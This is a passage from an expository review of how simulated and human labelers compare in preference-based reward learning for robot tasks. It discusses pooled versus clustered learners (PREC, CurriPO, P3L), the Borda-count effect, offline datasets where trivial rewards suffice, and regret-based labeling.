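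The more realistic noise also produced a worse final model. When a model was trained on the noisy simulated labels, human judges preferred its responses to a fixed competitor's 43% of the time. The rate was 50% for a model trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels and 44% for the starting model, before training on either set of labels. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend a consistent annotator for training models intended for use.

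Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiments vary error and preference separately, but they use the same error settings for every labeler. The experiments therefore can't show whether a method would mistake an unreliable labeler for one with unusual preferences.

### Errors that the rules leave out

Most of these rules draw each error independently, but people's errors may be correlated. If a camera angle hides a dragging foot, everyone who watches the clip may call the gait good. When 15 people each label a clip wrongly 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.4% of the time. If they all fail on the same clips, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, however many people are asked. Shared errors also distort the spectral weights, because people who make the same error agree with each other and so look reliable. The myopic rule comes closest to producing shared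 errors, since two labelers with the same hidden model would misjudge the same segment in the same way. Kim and colleagues make even these errors less shared by applying the rule to a random fifth of the labels and giving each labeler a separate sample of segments.

None of the rules includes fatigue. A mistake rate of 20% stays the same from the first label to the last, whereas a person who tires might start at 5% and end at 35%. The average is the same, but a learner could do better with the tiring person by trusting the early labels more. In online training, the person would also be most tired when the agent is most skilled and its behaviour is harder to judge. Fatigue matters less in sessions of a few minutes, but the human feedback for Christiano and colleagues' experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours.

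The hidden reward model also stays fixed, so a simulated labeler's criteria never change. A person who has only seen robots fall over may call a shuffle good, then call it bad after watching a few robots walk properly. Each label reflects the person's judgment at the time, so neither is a slip. A simulation could include this by gradually changing the threshold or the preference weights as the labeler sees more segments. The learner would then need a rule for choosing which version of the labeler to satisfy, and the researcher would have to decide which version to use for scoring the final policy.

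## What do experiments with distinct labelers show?

The simplest way to learn from people who want different things is to fit one reward model to all their labels, ignoring who gave which. Researchers have used synthetic populations to compare this pooled learner with learners that sort labelers into groups, fit a reward model for each labeler, or adapt to a new user after a few questions. A short calculation shows a problem with the pooled learner that more labels can't fix.

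### One reward model for everyone

Kim and colleagues include a pooled learner in their comparison but don't work out what it should learn, so the following calculation is not theirs. Suppose each label comes from a randomly chosen labeler, and a share $q$ of the labelers would call a certain segment good. If the learned model gives the segment a score of $\hat R$, it predicts "good" with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\hat R})$. The average loss on that segment is

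$$-q \ln p - (1-q) \ln (1-p)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $\hat R$ is $p - q$, so the loss is smallest when $p = q$. A model flexible enough to fit every segment separately therefore converges to the log-odds of approval:

$$\hat R = \ln \frac{q}{1-q}$$

The learned reward depends on how many labelers approve of a segment, not on how much they like it. The table applies the formula to segments S1 to S3 and labelers A to C from the earlier example.

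| Segment | Mean score | Approval at 0.5 | Learned reward | Approval at 0.65 | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.56 | 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 1 of 3 | −0.69 |
| S2 | 0.58 | 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 1 of 3 | −0.69 |
| S3 | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | rises without limit | 0 of 3 | falls without limit |

With a threshold of 0.5, the pooled learner ranks S3 first. With a threshold of 0.65, it ranks S3 last, although S3 has the highest mean score and no labeler's weights have changed. An agent trained on the second model would choose S1, which B scores at only 0.35, over S3, which all three labelers score at 0.60.

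The reversal happens because all the labelers have the same threshold. Suppose instead that thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the labelers' weights. Of the labelers who score a segment at 0.6, 60% would then call it good, so each segment's approval share would equal its mean score, and the pooled learner would rank S3 first, S2 second and S1 last. Equally strict labelers may therefore make pooling look worse than it would be with people, who differ in strictness.

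#### Comparisons and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a similar result for pairwise labels. A pooled learner ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and a model that can assign any reward to any option. At minimum loss, each option's predicted number of wins matches its number in the labels, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite, so an option with more wins must have a higher learned reward.

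In the example, S3 beats each of the other segments for two out of three labelers, so it wins 67% of its comparisons. S2 wins 50% and S1 wins 33%. This order matches the mean scores and doesn't depend on a threshold.

The Borda order and the mean don't always agree, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct this counterexample:

| Option | Value to people | Mean value | Average share of comparisons won |
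|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

Option a has the highest mean value and would win a majority vote against either b or c. The pooled learner still ranks b first because b beats c so often. Without c, it would rank a first. So even when the labels contain no errors, the learned order of two segments can depend on whether the pool includes a third that hardly anyone would choose.

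Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of mean values from pooled comparisons. Suppose half the people in one population gain 3 from an option and the other half lose 1, so the mean is 1. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the mean is −1. In both populations, half the people choose this option over one worth 0, so a learner can't tell the populations apart from those labels. It could tell them apart from numerical scores, and a model fitted to such scores by least squares converges to the mean.

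Under mild conditions, pooling ranks options in the order of their mean values if people's values differ from those means only by independent random amounts, with the same distribution for every option. This assumption describes random errors in judgment reasonably well, but not a population in which some people want speed and others want low effort.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theory with two equally common types of synthetic labeler, who compared numbers from 0 to 1. Both types valued a number below 0.8 at the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, one type valued it at twice the number and the other at zero. At 0.8, the Borda count drops from about 0.90 to 0.45, while the mean value keeps rising up to 1. The learned reward closely followed the Borda count. Their alternative method, which learns a distribution of values for each option, correctly found a wide spread only above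 0.8. This method can find where labelers disagree without knowing who gave each label, but it doesn't produce a policy for each labeler.

Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If B falsely ranked S3 last, all three segments would win half of their comparisons, and B's favourite, S2, would tie for first. Synthetic labelers lie to gain an advantage only if someone programs them to, and none of the robot experiments below includes such labelers.

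Even when everyone has to share one policy, *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) learns each party's preferences separately before choosing that policy. This lets the designer choose the rule for combining preferences instead of unintentionally using the Borda count.

### Sorting labelers into groups

Kim and colleagues train a few policies and assign each labeler to one of them. They call the method PREC, short for Preference-based Reward Clustering. It has five steps:

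1. A neural network called the encoder learns to predict how the robot's state changes after each action. This step uses no labels, so labeling errors can't affect it. The encoder then stays fixed.
2. The program creates a small reward model, called a head, for each group. The researchers choose the number of groups.
3. For each labeler, the program calculates how probable that person's labels are under each head. It assigns the labeler to the head that explains the labels best, after allowing for a fixed prior weight on each group.
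4. Each head trains on its own members' labels at full weight and on everyone else's labels at a weight of 0.05.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 eight times, then trains one policy for each head.

Fifty labels can identify a labeler's group even when each label is weak evidence. If one head typically gives each answer from a labeler a probability of 70% and another gives it 60%, the 50 answers together are $(0.7/0.6)^{50}$, or more than 2,000, times as likely under the first head.

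The small weight in step 4, which Kim and colleagues call a leak, keeps a head with few members from overfitting their labels. It affects small groups much more than large ones. In a population of 30, a group of 15 gets about 5% of its training weight from outsiders. A group of two gets 41%, because 28 outsiders at 0.05 each add 1.4 to the members' 2. The leak therefore stabilises a small minority's reward model partly by pulling it towards everyone else's preferences.

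Repeating steps 3 and 4 provably never lowers a certain measure of fit, and the measure settles at a finite value. This doesn't guarantee that the groups are correct, so Kim and colleagues tested them against the hidden weights. They used 30 labelers with 50 labels each and compared PREC with five other ways of forming groups. The table gives silhouette scores, averaged over the four robots.

| Method | Uses the descriptors | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
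|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | no | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Similarity of liked and disliked segments | no | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Separate neural network for each labeler | no | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Average descriptors of good minus bad segments | yes | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Separate logistic regression for each labeler | yes | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | no | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

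With two groups, PREC has little advantage, and on the walker the logistic regressions do slightly better (0.64 against 0.63). With five groups, PREC scores twice as high as the best alternative, even though only the alternative has access to the descriptors. The gap is smallest on the walker, where PREC scores 0.37 and the alternative 0.25.

Kim and colleagues explain that the other methods estimate each labeler's preferences before forming groups, so errors in those estimates carry over into the groups. PREC instead combines labels from similar people while it forms the groups. With five equal groups, each head would learn from 300 labels instead of 50. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes both the encoder and the grouping method. Testing a version that used the descriptors and still formed groups jointly would separate the two effects. Grouping the labelers by their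 true weights would also show how high the silhouette score could go for these populations.

### Measuring satisfaction

Good groups are useful only if they lead to better policies. For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues collected 50 labels per labeler on the Hopper and the walker, and 100 on the HalfCheetah and the Ant. They then used each labeler's hidden weights to calculate its satisfaction with its policy, which they call its utility. They summarise the utilities $u_1, \dots, u_N$ in three ways:

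- *Utilitarian welfare* is the mean, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i$.
- *Egalitarian welfare* is the mean among the worst-off 30%, which here means nine of the 30 labelers.
- *Nash welfare* is the geometric mean, $(\prod_i u_i)^{1/N}$, which falls sharply if anyone's utility is close to zero.

Utilitarian welfare (the mean utility) and Nash welfare (the geometric mean) can favour different policies. If one policy gives three labelers utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.62. If another policy gives all three 0.65, both means are 0.65. Utilitarian welfare favours the first policy and Nash welfare the second.

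Kim and colleagues compared PREC with a pooled learner, a pooled learner with strong regularisation, separate reward models for each labeler, and two methods that learn a code for each labeler's preferences. With error-free labels, PREC with three or five groups had the highest welfare on every robot by all three measures. This largely held at both levels of simulated error. The researchers had to rewrite three of the other methods for good/bad labels and offline training, so the results are weaker evidence of how well those methods work in their original form.

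The table shows PREC's welfare, averaged over the versions with two, three and five groups.

| Robot | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.785 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.753 |
| Walker | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.572 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.427 |

On the Ant, the average score is below 0.5, the threshold at which a labeler would call a segment good, and the worst-off labelers' scores are far below it. PREC can be the best method in the comparison and still serve many labelers poorly. It's possible that no policy could satisfy them. Training a policy directly on each labeler's hidden scores would show how much satisfaction is achievable, but the comparison doesn't include such a policy.

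Kim and colleagues also removed parts of the method. On the Hopper, replacing the pretrained encoder lowered mean utility from 0.766 to 0.643, while removing the leak lowered it only to 0.747. On the walker, the leak mattered more for the worst-off labelers, whose mean utility fell from 0.481 to 0.364 without it. One reported result must be wrong, because the Ant without either part has a geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary mean of 0.413, and a geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary mean of the same numbers.

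#### When individual models are better

The drawback of grouping is that members of a group share a policy even if their preferences differ somewhat. Whether grouping is still worthwhile depends on how many labels each person gives. Kim and colleagues varied this number on the Hopper. With 10 to 50 labels per person, PREC did much better than both the pooled learner and individual models. With 500, individual models had the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare. PREC would then be useful mainly where someone has to test and approve every policy before deployment, which is the situation they designed it for.

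The pooled learner, by contrast, had the highest or nearly the highest egalitarian welfare with few labels, but this fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels per person. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to increasingly diverse and conflicting preferences. But the same people give the labels in both cases, so the proportion of conflicting labels shouldn't change much. The approval formula suggests another explanation. The learner may at first pick up only what nearly everyone wants, such as staying upright, but with more labels it can fit the majority's approval more closely and start to favour movements that the minority dislikes.

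### When an accurate reward model isn't enough

Kim and Choi find that reinforcement learning often fails to produce a good policy for a user even when that user's reward model is accurate. They train each user's model until it predicts at least 90% of held-out comparisons correctly, then use it to train a policy. For a simulated user who wanted the HalfCheetah to run at a speed of 5, the standard method reached a satisfaction of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extending the training from 400,000 to 3.2 million steps didn't improve this.

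Their method, CurriPO, uses the differences between users to help with training. A policy that runs at speed 4 for one user is a much better starting point for reaching speed 5 than a robot that moves at random. Starting with a random policy, the program repeats these steps:

1. It runs each saved policy briefly and scores the movement with every user's learned reward model. The result is a percentile, which compares the movement with the segments in the original data.
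2. It finds each user's best percentile so far. Among the users at or above the 60th percentile, it selects the one with the lowest.
3. It takes that user's best policy and trains it for another 400,000 steps on the user's reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.
4. It saves the result, so any later user can start from it.

Training stops when every user has reached the 90th percentile or the allotted training steps run out. Each user then gets the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest.

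Kim and Choi tested populations of 12 and 100 users on four tasks, with and without simulated errors. CurriPO achieved between 1.2 and 2.1 times the mean satisfaction of the best alternative. The table shows the results for 100 users without simulated errors. Each column for other methods gives the best result among them.

| Task | Mean, other methods | Mean, CurriPO | Worst-off user, other methods | Worst-off user, CurriPO |
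|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed | 0.352 | 0.512 | 0.075 | 0.235 |
| HalfCheetah, speed and energy | 0.227 | 0.319 | 0.074 | 0.155 |
| Hopper, speed | 0.318 | 0.415 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.145 | 0.280 | 0.019 | 0.077 |

Kim and Choi measure egalitarian welfare by the single worst-off user, which is harsher than the worst-off 30% used for PREC. CurriPO did best by this measure in 15 of 16 settings, but the absolute scores were still low, and on the Hopper tasks the worst-off user got almost nothing they wanted.

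As the population grew from 12 to 100 users, training time rose only from 1.1 to 1.6 hours. The other methods' training times rose from 2.6–5.7 hours to 22–48 hours, because most of them train a separate policy for each user.

Two controls support the explanation that users help one another. To test whether part of the gain came from letting each user choose from many policies, Kim and Choi gave the other methods the same choice, which raised their mean satisfaction by at most about 0.05. They also trained on the same users in random order. Satisfaction for the target speed of 5 was then 0.128, compared with 0.445 in CurriPO's order, so starting from other users' policies isn't enough without a sensible order.

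Another control removed the 60th-percentile rule, so the program always trained for the worst-served user. Average satisfaction in the 100-user settings fell from 0.365 to 0.208, presumably because the program was training for users whom no existing policy could yet help.

The results with simulated errors are harder to interpret. Kim and Choi check the 90% accuracy requirement against error-free labels, even when the reward models train on noisy ones, so every model is fairly accurate before policy training begins. With real people, no error-free labels would be available for this check, and some reward models might never reach the required accuracy.

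### Labels without names

PREC and CurriPO both require a record of who gave each label. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, introduce P3L, which aims to work without one. P3L represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, $\phi(\tau)$. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the preferred one's. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the directions in which these differences vary most. One direction might separate comparisons where the labeler preferred fast driving from those where the labeler preferred keeping right.

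A new user answers some comparisons, and the program weights each direction $w_i$ by how well it predicts the answers:

$$k_i \propto \exp\left(\text{average of } \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_i \cdot (\phi(\tau_A) - \phi(\tau_B))}}\right)$$

where $\tau_A$ is the trajectory the user preferred. The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the direction gives to the user's answers. The program includes each direction and its opposite, because one person may want more of something that another wants less of. If a direction doesn't help to predict a user's answers, it and its opposite get similar weights and nearly cancel out.

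Kalra and colleagues also built a version that uses labelers' identities to learn the representation. They compared both versions with a single pooled reward model and with Poddar and colleagues' method, which also needs identities. Each synthetic user cared about only one objective. In a simulated kitchen, for example, one user wanted the robot to open the microwave and another wanted it to move the kettle. The table gives the share of held-out comparisons predicted correctly and the share of attempts in which the robot did the user's preferred task.

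| Learner | Identities | Accuracy, 2 tasks | Success, 2 tasks | Accuracy, 4 tasks | Success, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | no | 50% | 27% | 55% | 0% |
| Poddar and colleagues | yes | 50% | 36% | 52% | 10% |
| P3L | yes | 100% | 83% | 78% | 66% |
| P3L | no | 90% | 33% | 72% | 5% |

The pooled learner's 50% is expected when two users want opposite things, since any prediction that is right for one is wrong for the other. P3L predicts preferences well even without user identities, so the anonymous labels contain information about the different objectives. But the anonymous version's policies were much worse than its predictions. With two tasks, it predicted 90% of comparisons correctly but succeeded less often than a method that predicted no better than chance. This fits what Kim and Choi found with accurate reward models. Prediction accuracy alone doesn't show whether users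 would get the behaviour they want.

Results were better on a robot arm that had to reach one of four goals. The anonymous version predicted 94% of comparisons correctly, and its policies earned 28.6 points, compared with 20.4 for the better of two versions of the earlier method and 16.7 for pooling. Kalra and colleagues also left out one type of user during training, then asked a user of that type 30 questions. On this task, the anonymous version predicted 94% of that user's comparisons correctly, compared with 42% for the method of Poddar and colleagues. The advantage in policy reward was smaller, at 22.7 against 19.6.

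*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2025) learns a set of reward functions that represent different trade-offs between objectives, according to Kalra and colleagues. Someone still has to decide which of these functions suits a new user, which P3L's questions are meant to determine directly.

### Grading with the function that made the labels

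In the experiments with PREC and CurriPO, the same function generates a labeler's answers and grades the policy that labeler receives. This is a fair test of whether the learner can recover a hidden preference from labels. But if the function leaves out something people would notice, such as jerky leg movements, neither the labels nor the grades will reflect it.

Researchers can reduce this problem by grading the final policies in a second way, either by asking people to judge videos of them or by using a measure that did not produce the labels. For example, one formula for gait regularity could produce the labels and a different one could produce the grades. If PREC still ranked first, its advantage would be less likely to depend on the exact formula. Kim and Choi leave tests with real users to future work.

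The hidden function can also influence training indirectly, as with the 90% accuracy requirement in the CurriPO experiments. Kalra and colleagues choose the number of directions in P3L by testing several values, and acknowledge that having to fix it in advance is a limitation. Researchers could address both problems by choosing all settings on one synthetic population, using only its noisy labels, and reporting results on another.

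### Choosing what labelers can want

Researchers also decide which qualities the labelers care about. A population with three descriptors can't show how a learner would handle a fourth. Results can also change quickly as preferences become more varied. In the kitchen, the accuracy of P3L with identities fell from 100% with two possible tasks to 84% with three and 78% with four. The experiments that left out one type of user are a useful control, but the new user still wanted something the simulator already measured.

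The spacing of preferences matters too. The CurriPO experiments use evenly spread speeds, so there will usually be a user at 4 to help train a policy for a user at 5. A real population might have many people who want a slow robot, a few who want a very fast one and nobody in between. Removing the middle users from the simulation would test whether CurriPO can still train policies for the users who want a fast robot.

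A good control for PREC would add labelers who care about a quality the others ignore, or who differ in strictness. Kim and colleagues vary only the distribution of weights, which shows that the grouping doesn't depend on one convenient distribution but doesn't test either of these cases.

### Data that make the reward unimportant

Another problem with offline experiments is that a policy may perform well because the recorded data contain good behaviour, even if the learned reward is useless. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested this in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using 17 datasets, most of them from D4RL, the collection Kim and colleagues also use. They replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward, then trained policies as usual. The table shows some of the results, measured by the true reward.

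| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1152 | 1193 | 964 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 623 | 616 | 587 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 670 | 402 | 561 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |

On the Hopper data, a constant reward worked about as well as the true one, because the training algorithm imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. If all rewards are zero, it gives every action the same weight and just copies the data. Copying fails in the mazes, where the recorded robot travelled to many different places and only some of its movements lead to the goal.

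Kim and colleagues train their policies with implicit Q-learning, which also imitates recorded actions, weighted by their estimated advantage. Four fifths of their data come from medium and expert policies, so a policy that only copied the data might already satisfy many labelers. Much of the Hopper's mean utility of 0.766 could come from this imitation. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because all the methods use the same data and training algorithm, and a constant reward can't produce different policies for different groups. The silhouette scores aren't affected, since they depend only on the groups. But without a policy trained on a constant reward, we can't tell how much of the satisfaction comes from learning the labelers' preferences.

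The kitchen results have the same weakness. In the two-task version, Poddar and colleagues' method predicted preferences no better than chance, yet its policies succeeded 36% of the time. Those policies learned offline from recorded behaviour, which probably accounts for some of their success. CurriPO avoids this problem because its policies start from random behaviour and learn by acting in the simulator.

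Shin and colleagues suggest checking each dataset before using it to test reward learning. They measure how much performance drops when a trivial reward replaces the true one:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\text{true} - \text{best trivial result}}{\text{true} - \text{worst trivial result}}$$

The trivial results here include that of a random policy, and negative values count as zero. The drop is 11% for the HalfCheetah's medium and expert data and 87% for the small maze. The main tests used only the five datasets with a drop of about 20% or more.

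Run length can also teach a learner to stay upright, because any constant positive reward favours longer runs when a run ends with the robot falling. Kalra and colleagues prevent this by making all runs equally long. Hopper and walker runs normally end when the robot falls, so a control with a constant reward should include both a positive and a negative constant.

A stronger test is to teach behaviour that the data don't contain. Shin and colleagues used recordings of a robot moving between random points in an open maze to train it to circle the maze counter-clockwise, although no recording showed a complete circuit. They also asked six people to teach this, and all six succeeded. In the medium maze, their labels led to a score of 122.6 with the best method for choosing questions. The true reward gave 134.6, while the trivial rewards and the random policy gave at most 44.8. Combining all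 six people's labels worked better than most individuals' labels alone, as one might expect when everyone is teaching the same goal.

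## Do synthetic labels match those of real people?

Synthetic and human labels can match by agreeing about the same segments or by leading to policies that perform equally well. Experiments with real people suggest that neither kind of match guarantees the other. Such experiments are less common than they should be. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms were tested with anyone other than the papers' authors.

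### Fifty people per pair

Metcalf and colleagues collected the crowd's labels to test the error-free oracle. For each task (standing, walking and running), they trained one policy on the task's own reward, one on synthetic labels computed from that reward, and one on the crowd's labels. Each person read a description of the task and chose one of four answers: the first segment is better, the second is better, both are equally good, or "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label. The researchers dropped a pair if that answer was "cannot tell", which happened for at most 27 of the 200 pairs in a round.

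Each policy's score is its normalized return, which is the true reward it earns divided by what a policy trained directly on the true reward earns at the same stage. A value of 1 means that the policy trained on labels earns as much as the one trained on the true reward. The table shows averages over ten seeds.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps after the first round | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
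| | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round, human labels led to better policies than synthetic labels on all three tasks. The advantage soon disappeared, and the two kinds of label did about equally well over the first 190,000 steps. After the last round of labels, at step 190,000, synthetic labels did better on every task, by far the most on standing.

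Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early human advantage to ties. In the first round, the oracle never called a pair a tie, while the crowd called many pairs ties and had only weak preferences on most others. As in *B-Pref*, ties may have misled the learner less than forced choices. If two segments of a robot flailing on the ground differ by 0.1 points of reward, the usual formula gives the better one a 52% chance of being preferred. A tie trains the learner toward 50%, which is much closer to that figure than the 100% implied by the oracle's label. Adding ties to the synthetic labels would have tested this explanation directly.

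The later reversal is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues argue that once the robot's behaviour is close to the target, people can no longer guide it closer. But agreement between people, measured by Fleiss' κ (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The researchers take this as a sign that choosing became easier, which fits poorly with their explanation of the reversal.

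Another possible explanation is that people agreed on a standard that the reward formula doesn't capture. By the eighth round of the standing task, people agreed strongly on most pairs, yet their labels matched the synthetic ones less often on this task than on the other two. The normalized return can't distinguish a bad stance from one that people like but that scores low under the formula, because it uses the same formula as the synthetic labels.

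The end of labeling may also have contributed to the gap. After step 190,000, each policy trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels to correct the reward model, so errors that more labels might have fixed could keep distorting the policy's training. Continuing human labeling for a few more rounds would show how much of the gap this explains.

#### Similar policies from different labels

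The labels can be compared directly in the first round, where the crowd and the program judged the same 173 usable pairs. Their labels matched on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. The resulting policies differed in return by 0.18 for walking, 0.12 for standing and 0.05 for running. Returns were closest for running, where the labels agreed least, and Metcalf and colleagues conclude that similar performance doesn't require strong agreement.

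Ties explain part of this, because every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch with an oracle that never ties. Such mismatches do little harm when the segments are almost equal.

The result for running is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Running is the hardest of the three tasks, and even the policy trained on the true reward had probably learned very little 20,000 steps after the first round. All three policies would then get similar returns, whatever the labels. The normalized return for running over the first 190,000 steps supports this explanation. It averaged only about 0.4, presumably because the policy trained on the true reward pulled ahead.

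Agreement among people isn't a reliable guide to useful labels either. Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, and 100 chosen at random. For walking, the random pairs gave a return of 0.87, the most agreed-upon pairs 0.56, and the least agreed-upon pairs 0.49. The order was the same for standing, but for running the most agreed-upon pairs did slightly better than the random ones. Pairs that nearly everyone judges alike may be too obvious to teach the learner much.

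Metcalf and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels are good enough for developing methods and testing their components, although results may not carry over once labeling ends. Because they tested only one learning method, their experiment shows how much synthetic labels change that method's score, but not whether the labels change which of several methods performs best.

### What people were told to look for

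How well human and synthetic labels match can depend on the instructions given to labelers. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on 700 human comparisons for each of several simulated robots and compared them with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic ones. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. The main exception was the four-legged Ant, where human labels did much better.

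The researchers had told labelers to prefer an upright Ant and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but a less useful one. So the people did better partly because they had better instructions, and a program given the same rule might have done as well.

In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels outperformed the one trained on the game's true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns the true reward, but people tended to reward any progress towards passing. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On most of the Atari games, human labels were about as useful as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as useful as 40% fewer synthetic labels.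 Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels did worse because of labeling mistakes, differences between contractors who labeled the same run, and the uneven pace at which labels arrived.

These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results average three or five. One of the researchers labeled two of the robot tasks because time was short.

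Instructions also affect what counts as success. For their walking task, Metcalf and colleagues reused the 2017 instructions, which told people to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and, if that was roughly equal, the one whose body was higher. The instructions didn't mention gait. The crowd followed them, and the policy trained on the crowd's labels ended up running instead of walking, with both feet off the ground at once. It still earned 80% of the reference return after the last round.

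### Does the same method win?

For a researcher who uses synthetic labels to choose a method, the ranking of methods matters more than their scores. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), a different team from PREC's, tested three kinds of reward model on both human and scripted labels. The first judges each step by itself, the second has a memory of earlier steps, and the third, their own, also learns how much each moment of a segment should count. For the human labels, the researchers judged between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves. The scripted teacher chose the segment with the higher total task reward. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

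| Tasks | Labels | Single steps | Memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and walker | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

In the maze and robot arm tasks, the methods rank in the same order with scripted labels as with human ones. On the Hopper and walker tasks, the model with memory outperforms Preference Transformer when the labels are scripted, but the order reverses when they come from people.

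However, this reversal depends on one of the four locomotion datasets, which contains medium and expert Hopper behaviour. Its results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 38 points. Without it, the averages are 79.5, 85.5 and 93.8 with scripted labels and 64.0, 81.8 and 88.6 with human ones, so the order is the same. The reversal may therefore be due to chance. A more consistent difference is that the simpler models came closer to Preference Transformer with scripted labels. In the maze, Preference Transformer led the next best model by 11 points with scripted labels and 25 with human ones.

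Kim, Park and colleagues also compared people's labels directly with the script's and found that they often differed on all tasks. They conclude that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading and call for a new benchmark.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, repeated the comparison using a method that trains the policy on preferences without first fitting a reward model. They tested this method against Preference Transformer, paired with each of two policy-training algorithms. Their method had the best average with both human and scripted labels. One of the Preference Transformer pairings did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while the other methods hardly changed, which shows that error-free labels don't always make a learner look better. An and colleagues warn against treating the two kinds of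 label as interchangeable.

An and colleagues left out the ant maze because of what they call a crucial bug in its implementation. The maze results in the table above come from the same benchmark, so the large differences there call for some caution.

### Adding up rewards or measuring regret

Some disagreement comes from how synthetic labelers score a segment. In a maze example from Kim, Park and colleagues, the script scores an ant that is closer to the goal higher, although it has flipped onto its back, while the human labeler prefers the ant that is further away but still on its feet. In another example, the script doesn't account for a walker being about to fall. The sum of the rewards in a segment reflects what has already happened, but not the position the robot ends up in.

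Knox and colleagues proposed a different rule in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022). They scored segments by regret, which measures how much reward the agent gave up by not acting as well as possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that an agent could still collect from state $s$. If actions have certain outcomes and later rewards count in full, the regret of a segment is

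$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

A labeler prefers the segment with the larger total reward, $\sum_t r_t$, under the summed-reward rule and the segment with the smaller regret under the regret rule.

Suppose a robot loses one point for each step and gains ten points when it reaches a goal. A robot $d$ steps away can still collect at most $10 - d$ points. The table compares three segments of three steps each.

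| Segment | Distance at start | Distance at end | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: walks straight towards the goal | 10 | 7 | −3 | 0 − (−3 + 3) = 0 |
| B: steps forward, back and forward | 10 | 9 | −3 | 0 − (−3 + 1) = 2 |
| C: steps back, then forward twice to the goal | 1 | 0 | 7 | 9 − (7 + 0) = 2 |

The summed-reward rule gives A and B the same score, although only A heads steadily for the goal. It also scores C ten points higher than A, because C happened to start next to the goal. The regret rule ranks A above both. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did in a simple grid world.

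A labeler based on regret would probably give the same label as the person for the flipped ant. An ant on its back can't collect much more reward, so its $V^*$ at the end of the segment is low, even if the reward has no term for flipping. But regret doesn't capture qualities people care about if they have no effect on reward. If a walker can move just as fast with an ugly gait, the ugliness changes neither the total reward nor the regret.

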